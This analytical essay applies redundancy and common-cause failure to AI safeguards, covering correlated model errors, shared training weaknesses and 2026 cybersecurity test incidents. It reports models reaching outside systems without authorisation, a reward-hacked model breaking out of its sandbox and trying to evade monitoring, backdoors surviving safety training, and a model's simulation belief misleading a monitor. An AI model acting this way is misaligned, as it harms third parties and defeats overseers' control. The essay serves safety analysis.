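The first is that each added part brings a new chance of a failure that defeats all the others. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine protects against the failure of the first, but any engine can also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on one engine, that each engine has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping during a flight, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fatal fire. (These figures are only for illustration.) With n engines, the chance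 of losing the aircraft is about

(1/100)ⁿ + n/100,000.

This comes to about 1 in 8,300 with two engines, 1 in 32,000 with three, and 1 in 25,000 with four. The fourth engine raises the total risk because it increases the risk of fire by more than it reduces the risk of the engines stopping. A guard who works for the attackers is like the engine fire, and a larger guard force is more likely to include one.

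Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people take less care when they know others are doing the same job. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews without noticing. Norman suspects fewer reviewers would have done better, which is plausible but hard to establish from one crash. The third reason is overcompensation, as when drivers go faster once they have seat belts.

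Norman adds a fourth point, that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember.

Bunn (2004) gives the most detailed reply in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn accepts that guards are not like spare parts and adds to the list of dangers, noting for instance that managers who hire in a hurry may shorten training and background checks. But he points out that a larger force can also help. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and having more guards might persuade them to stay. The two-person rule also needs enough people to apply it. One traitor may be disastrous when five guards face three attackers, but should hardly matter when there are twenty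 guards.

Bunn mainly objects that nobody has measured how strong Sagan's effects are, and that the conclusion depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with three other assumptions. The table shows the result of each, counting the force as successful if at least one guard succeeds.

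| Effect of each additional guard on every guard's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards | 9 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 15 points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplies it by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% | 87% |
| Multiplies it by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% | over 99% |
| Starts at 10% and multiplies it by 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 53% | 82% | 99% |

With Sagan's figures, a third guard slightly reduces security and a sixth makes the force useless. A small change in the arithmetic keeps the force from becoming useless, and under the last assumption every guard up to the ninth clearly helps. Bunn doubts the result in the first row because so many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He proposes to settle the question with mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards, since guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence that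 they shirk.

Ghaffarzadegan lists other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards are redundant, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job alone. Ghaffarzadegan then simulated a site that keeps hiring. In his model, infiltrators made security fall, and shirking wasted effort and made the infiltrators more damaging. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to the other problems. The fall depends partly on his assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows. The simulation therefore supports a narrower warning than Sagan's, that supervision has to keep pace with hiring.

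The dispute applies to review as well as to guards. Carroll, in another of the replies, argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe. The studies that followed Fowler's letter had much the same effect, because while one was under way, officials could believe that somebody was dealing with the problem.

### Outside review of AI developers

Developers of advanced AI also assert that their systems are safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes how the company makes that judgement. OpenAI tests a model, estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. It then records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions in which they might no longer hold. This record resembles the case a weapon designer has to make, and an outsider could in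 principle challenge it in the same way.

OpenAI decides whether to involve any outside reviewers. Its framework says it "may" seek help from independent evaluators or ask experts for opinions to assist its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. The framework does not specify who selects or pays these experts, or what they are entitled to see. Sandia's assessors also work for the organisation they assess, but they have a budget that the designers do not control and a standing right to challenge any part of a design.

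In 2022 Congress required the Secretary of Defense to charter an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had worked with Congress to get the study. The department still set up the review of its own weapons, but it had no choice about whether to hold one. Congress received a briefing on the results in 2024.

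Access is a particular difficulty with AI because outsiders may not examine the riskiest version of a model. At a briefing in September 2026, two researchers from the think tank GovAI said that developers often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off, so published safety tests may not reflect how the models are used (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models in this way during tests that went wrong. OpenAI's framework covers models in internal use only "in some cases". A reviewer who saw only the public version could miss the risks of internal use, just as an assessor who inspected a bomb only in storage could miss the risks of carrying it on an aircraft.

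Access to records may not be enough either. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators used AI tools to review the agents' records. Alan Chan, one of the GovAI researchers, called those tools "super, super unreliable". Reviewers without ties to the industry are also scarce. Chan had just published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. His criticism was blunt, and these ties do not discredit it, but a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

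OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable, but the framework gives outside experts no power to stop a release. Sandia's assessors could not block a weapon design on their own either. Their findings kept unsafe designs out of the stockpile because Peurifoy agreed with them and would not sign off on the designs. An outside reviewer of AI similarly depends on someone inside the company who has the authority to refuse a release and is willing to use it.

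Like the W69, AI systems already in use are harder to deal with. For models covered by European law, OpenAI promises to do a new assessment and, where appropriate, update its report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. It also says it may add safeguards after release, but its framework does not specify when it would have to withdraw a model.

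## Where safeguards in AI systems share failure modes

A fire can disable both of a weapon's stronglinks because they are inside the same weapon. Safeguards on AI systems can also fail together from one cause, which is called a common-cause failure, though the cause is rarely physical. Developers train most models in much the same way, so a weakness in the method can undermine several safeguards. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a model that checks another may miss its errors. An operator can also switch off, misconfigure or leave out several protections in the same place, so none of them is working when something goes wrong.

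The case about training methods rests mostly on argument. Researchers have measured shared errors on a large scale, but mainly with exam questions rather than safeguards. The evidence on protections that were missing together comes from a handful of real incidents in 2026, as described by the organisations involved.

### Shared training methods

Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Three of the techniques fit easily into how developers already build models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual training on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does some or all of the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

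The other four differ more from one another. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens it. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not act on goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats.

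The table gives their verdicts. "Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique, and "?" means that they found the answer unclear.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? (text: yes) | No |
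| Models learn early in training to feign good aims | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No (text: possibly) |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No (text: possibly) |
| Training on one narrow fault causes misbehaviour in many areas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

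RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six vulnerabilities, and RLHF has all of them except collusion, which it avoids only because people supply the ratings. All three methods adjust a model that has learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of text, and they depend on a supervisor that can tell good work from bad. Using all three therefore gives a developer little more protection than using one if the model has learned to pretend to have good aims, or if its work has become too hard to judge.

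Some experiments also suggest that safeguards can share failure modes. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. RLHF, adversarial training and further training on good examples did not reliably remove the backdoor, even in combination. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar case. Researchers had proposed "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two had much the same effect.

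Dung and Mai's paper is inconsistent about iterated amplification. According to the table, the technique is not vulnerable to deception or collusion. According to the text, it may be prone to both, because the AI systems working on different subtasks could deceive people or cooperate against them. The paper's discussion doesn't resolve the inconsistency. In one passage, only debate and Scientist AI are exempt from the danger of early deception, which agrees with the text. In another, iterated amplification is one of the two techniques with the fewest failure modes, which fits the table better. If the text is right, iterated amplification is vulnerable to four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering, and the case for prioritizing it is weaker. The result for the three cheap techniques is the same either way.

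Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory", and there are other reasons for caution. They deliberately chose general conditions that were likely to affect many techniques, so some overlap was to be expected. A "yes" in their table also doesn't indicate how often a technique would fail. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to sudden jumps in capability but fail at different levels of capability. The table lists possible shared causes of failure but does not estimate β, the share of failures they account for in the beta-factor model.

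The analysis also leaves out most of AI control, since it excludes monitoring, adversarial testing and governance. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they differ so much from training techniques. But training can affect monitoring. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on a model's chain of thought. The company tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide the reasoning that some monitors rely on. It does not report that any model learned to do so.

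Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The simulations cannot show whether real safeguards would have held, but they suggest that one fault in training can strain alignment, containment and monitoring at the same time.

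Some techniques fail in different ways, but they tend to have greater drawbacks. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will accept such drawbacks while they fear falling behind, but suggest that publicly funded projects might. Their less demanding suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because their table lists dangerous generalisation as the only failure mode that would defeat both. However, they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system. Sandia had a similar difficulty when it wanted different weaklinks for each stronglink but could find few acceptable ones.

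### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another. Even a model from a different company may be less independent than it seems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

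When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. A customer who paired them because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

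Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two strangers might well pick the same one. Kim and colleagues' main measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong, which matters more for a safeguard.

Goel and colleagues used a measure that takes this into account. They started from an existing one, error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were independent:

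(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose that two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. With independent errors, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, the measure is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

In that case both models are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, more than five times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to include the models' confidence. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

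Nobody has established what causes this trend. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of it. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that shared training methods may be partly responsible. Models with a different architecture did not clearly avoid it.

Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model, from Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model, from Meta, 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. Kim and colleagues found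 that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, the chance of an applicant being rejected by all of them would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. In the simulation, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, so the employers' decisions were far from independent. Some of this agreement may reflect good judgement about unsuitable applicants, because all the employers were filling the same job.

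Most of the models in these two studies are now old. Kim and colleagues' examples include Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Goel and colleagues' judges include Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all from 2024. The trend towards more similar mistakes may not have continued since then, but two studies from 2026 give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the weaker of the two studies. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet to forecast 568 events from a prediction website. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together in exact proportion. Some of the events had happened before the models were trained, so the outcomes may have been in their training data, but leaving out the events most likely to be affected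 barely changed the result.

The method itself pushes this correlation up. Spiro counted each outcome as 1 or 0 and subtracted it from the forecast. If an event happens, every forecast below 1 is too low, so even unrelated forecasters err in the same direction. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters choose numbers at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would have a correlation of

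0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86,

though the forecasters share no ideas at all. The figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models think alike, as is Spiro's estimate, based on it, that the three are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. Spiro points out that earlier research found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That contrast would be telling if the earlier research used the same kind of question and the same calculation.

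Spiro also found that, before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters were too confident about roughly the same topics as the models. This is presumably because the models had learned from what people wrote. If so, a human reviewer may share some of a model's blind spots. But the comparison covered only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence from newer models. The study tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The panel included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with several older and weaker models such as Llama 3.3 and a 2024 version of Command R. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843.

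The 15 models had an average score of about 0.75. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about 2 per cent of the questions, but it was wrong on almost 16 per cent. Weak models, the worst of which scored 0.577, therefore cannot explain most of the vote's shortfall against the best model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

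At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though with 15 models and four options, some of those answers may have been lucky. An operator of safety monitors can let a single objection stop an action instead of following the majority, which would make use of a lone model that is right. However, some models were right and others wrong on 67 per cent of the questions, so sending every disagreement to human review would have meant reviewing at least two-thirds of them.

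Some of the shared failures came from the questions rather than the models. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a document that no model had received, and one contained a mistake in an answer option. Even safeguards with very different internal designs can fail together because they all lack the same information.

All four studies used questions or ratings in which the models had no reason to deceive anyone, and none measured how often two monitors would miss the same dangerous action. Still, it is unsafe to assume that monitors from different companies fail independently, given these studies and the finding that programs written separately by AI agents often fail on the same inputs.

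### Protections missing at the same time

Even a monitor with excellent judgement gives no protection if it is turned off. In several cybersecurity tests that came to light in July and August 2026, AI models reached computer systems outside the tests after testers lowered some protections on purpose and lost others by accident. The tests measured how well models could attack computer systems, so the testers had a reason to remove the safeguards that normally stop such attacks.

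| Test | Lowered on purpose | Misconfigured or flawed | Not in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Safeguards used in public products | Isolation from the internet | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
| An outside partner's tests of Anthropic models | Cyber safeguards | Isolation from the internet | Clear limits in the prompts |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | Some safeguards | Isolation from the internet | Not stated |
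| UK AI Security Institute's test | Cyber safeguards and isolation from the internet | Some task prompts | Live monitoring built for the test |

OpenAI's tests led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two further gaps. OpenAI did not run chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, though it already used them on many other activities. It had tested the sandbox, but the sandbox still contained flaws the company did not know about.

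These gaps had different causes. OpenAI turned off the deployment safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on major training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. Neither choice caused the flaws in the sandbox, but both applied to the same tests, so those tests relied on the sandbox far more than a public product would have.

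OpenAI later estimated what the missing layers would have contributed. It said that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also said that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour in the incident after studying it, so a monitor running in July might have done less well.

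OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without cyber safeguards and, contrary to their prompts, had internet access because of a misconfiguration. No prompt specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

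Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It needed several layers, including explicit limits in the prompt, a check that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a test. Because one partner built all the tests, a single mistake could affect four Claude models over several months.

A supplier can also be a common cause of failure at several companies. OpenAI (2026) reported that a similar misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during tests by Irregular, a security firm. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents in the same environment involving other developers' models. Hiring an outside tester adds a check, but one faulty test environment can expose every company that uses the same tester.

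The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access in its test and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it did both to imitate the conditions of a capable human attacker. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, of which 17 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

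Some of the prompts misled the agents into believing that they had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it. The institute had no live monitoring designed for the test. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet because, it explained, such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The institute had thus omitted one safeguard partly because it trusted another. Brewer similarly warned that an extra safeguard can encourage people to take more risks.

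Other protections worked, and these had not depended on the choices that weakened the rest. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The agents did not break out of the sandbox into the institute's other systems. A person outside the institute rejected malicious code that one agent had submitted to a public software project. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

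### A monitor that believes the model

Anthropic's later assessment contains a more troubling example of shared failure, because it involves a safeguard that would have been running. The company tested whether various monitors would have caught its incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably did. The cyber classifiers from a public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

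Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. The monitor accepted this reasoning and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

The monitor was meant to catch the model's faulty reasoning, but that same reasoning disabled the monitor. This dependence arises because the monitor takes its evidence from the model, so it can occur even if the two were trained differently and have different blind spots. The other monitors did better, which suggests that a mixture of monitors can help, though Anthropic tested them on only a few incidents that it already knew about.

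### Tests and ordinary use

All three organisations replied that the tests differed from public deployment. OpenAI said the incidents at AISI and Irregular happened under conditions that "did not reflect ordinary deployment". AISI said the models it tested were not commercially available in that configuration, and that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, and said its public products have safeguards that these tests lacked.

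The reply is right that the incidents cannot be used to estimate how often a public chatbot would attack an outside system, because the testers had removed protections that members of the public cannot remove. The incidents were also rare. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious as the four it had already identified. Testers also have a good reason to remove protections, since a test with every safeguard on might show only that the safeguards work, not what the model can do.

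Despite this reply, the incidents still matter for AI control because they involved real outside systems, even if the exercises were not real. Developers also test their most capable models before release, so the models that most need safeguards may be tested with the fewest. AISI itself noted the risk from capable agents in internal research and other privileged settings. Safeguards are sometimes reduced outside testing too. Anthropic says that some partners have access to Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and in August it was still preparing guidance for them. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic's immediate response to the incidents was to call for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely.

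The organisations have since tried to stop one lapse from removing every layer of protection. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI has also designed new controls so that a single compromise does not give access to the internet or other internal networks. Anthropic has asked its outside testers to isolate tests from the internet by default, check the isolation before each test, state the limits in every prompt, and monitor the model throughout.

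These measures deal with missing protections better than with shared errors. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models, and that this will help monitoring, alignment and security keep pace with growing capability. But all three would then depend on the judgement of similar models. If those models share blind spots with the models they guard against, a mistake that gets past the monitor may also get past the other two safeguards.

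## How independence can be tested, and what tests cannot show

Testers can check whether two safeguards share a blind spot by giving both the same cases and counting how many both fail on. They then compare this count with the number expected if their failures were independent. A much higher count means that the failures are related.

Testers don't need to know how either safeguard works inside, but they need to observe enough failures to count. The best-known experiments therefore use ordinary computer programs, which fail often enough to study and cost little to run a million times.

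### Expected and observed overlap

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use a simple formula for a pair of programs. (An LLM is a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.) If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the number of tests that both should fail by chance is

F₁ × F₂ / T.

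Suppose that there are ten tests, and that the first program fails four of them and the second fails five. The second program fails half of all the tests, so by chance it should fail about half of the four that defeat the first:

4 × 5 / 10 = 2.

If the second program fails all four, the overlap is twice what independence predicts. With so few tests, this could still be luck, since independent failures would overlap completely about 1 time in 42. Nogueira and colleagues therefore divide the excess by the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation. Here the standard deviation is about 0.8, so the excess of 2 is about 2.4 standard deviations.

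The formula adjusts for how often each program fails, so two bad programs do not appear related merely because both fail a lot. However, it treats every test as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that uneven difficulty alone can make separately written programs fail together, so a high count of joint failures could mean that two programs contain the same mistake or only that they both tend to fail on the same inputs. The difference hardly matters to someone who relies on one program to catch the other's errors.

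### Twenty-seven student programs

The classic experiment is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. A program entered the experiment only if it passed 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and checked 241 outputs per input against a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

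For a group of programs, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails).

If failures are independent, both probabilities can be calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. These rates were low. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two or more programs should therefore have failed on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than predicted, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

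Similar teaching at one university does not explain the result, because all the shared faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One such fault arose when programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures by the formula for pairs would be about 0.01, compared with the actual 37.

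Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Critics could object that the programmers were students and that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the program written by their most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. By 1991 other researchers' experiments had confirmed the finding. Knight and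 Leveson concluded that voting among programs might still work but might be less reliable than independence predicts, and they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until more evidence was available.

### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents in 2026. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test. As in 1986, they then ran the programs on a million random inputs.

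| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs should fail, if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents had 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected under independence, compared with ten times for the students. This comparison is misleading because one very bad program makes the agents seem more independent. It failed so often that its chance overlaps with the other programs account for about 85 of the agents' 115 expected joint failures. Among the 13 Pascal programs, which did not include it, 2.7 joint failures would be expected under independence, but there were 419.

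The number was also 419 among the Python programs and among the Rust programs, which suggests that a single mistake caused nearly all the joint failures. The mistake was probably in the geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than necessary. Agents from different companies made this error in all three languages.

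Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. Their evidence is stronger for difficulty than for ambiguity. Ambiguous wording explains some errors in comparing angles, but the circle error is a mistake in geometry.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible panel of three programs, 17,296 in all, with each panel deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a panel. About 68 per cent of the panels never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

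Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which produced more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each. The worst panel still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of its three programs contained the circle error, and voting does not protect against an error that most members share.

Choosing OpenAI's Codex would have worked better than voting, since none of the 11 programs it contributed failed on any input. But the entry test gave no reason to choose Codex, because all 48 programs had passed it.

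### How much voting gains

Nogueira and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks, using 12 models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary tests, the average pair's overlap in failures was 2.04 standard deviations above the expected number. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, it was 3.39 above.

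Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more closely related on difficult inputs. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases, and the same strength of relationship produces a higher score when there are more tests. The extra tests alone would raise the ordinary-test score of 2.04 to about 3, so only a small part of the difference between the two scores is likely to reflect a closer relationship.

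A second measure shows how much the overlap costs. It divides the actual gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have given. Suppose that single programs are right 80 per cent of the time, a vote among them is right 84 per cent of the time, and independence would have made it 90 per cent. The measure is then

(84 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.4.

The table gives the results for panels of three and five programs. "Mixed" means that a panel included at least two different models, languages or prompt styles.

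| Panel | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All panels | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model wrote every program | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mixed models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mixed languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Mixed prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting therefore achieved less than half of the possible gain, and adding two more programs barely raised that share. Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt made little difference. Panels that combined GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, achieving 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. The failures of these two models were also less related than those of any other pair.

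Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. The most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, but one of the two, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 on its own. No combination beat the best single model. The same was true when 15 models voted on questions about Colombian law.

Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that programs can fail in different ways for the same reason. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in it were arranged. A tester who counted only joint failures might have judged these programs fairly independent, even though a different set of inputs might have made most of them fail together.

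The study left out the largest models, and contest problems are more clearly specified than most real software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes their result a best case, because vague requirements would be another cause of shared failures. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What a clean record supports

All these experiments had thousands of failures to analyse. A safeguard against catastrophe should produce hardly any, so testers usually have only a run of successes. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance of n successes in a row, to 5 per cent gives the highest failure probability q that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence. For large n this is about

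3/n.

Darby (2018), in the Sandia presentation *Estimating Uncertainty for Meeting Probabilistic Goals*, warns against using the observed failure rate rather than an upper confidence limit. The observed rate is zero after either ten or a million trials without a failure. At 90 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is 20 per cent after the ten trials and 2.3 in a million after the million.

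| Trials without a failure | Highest failure probability still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

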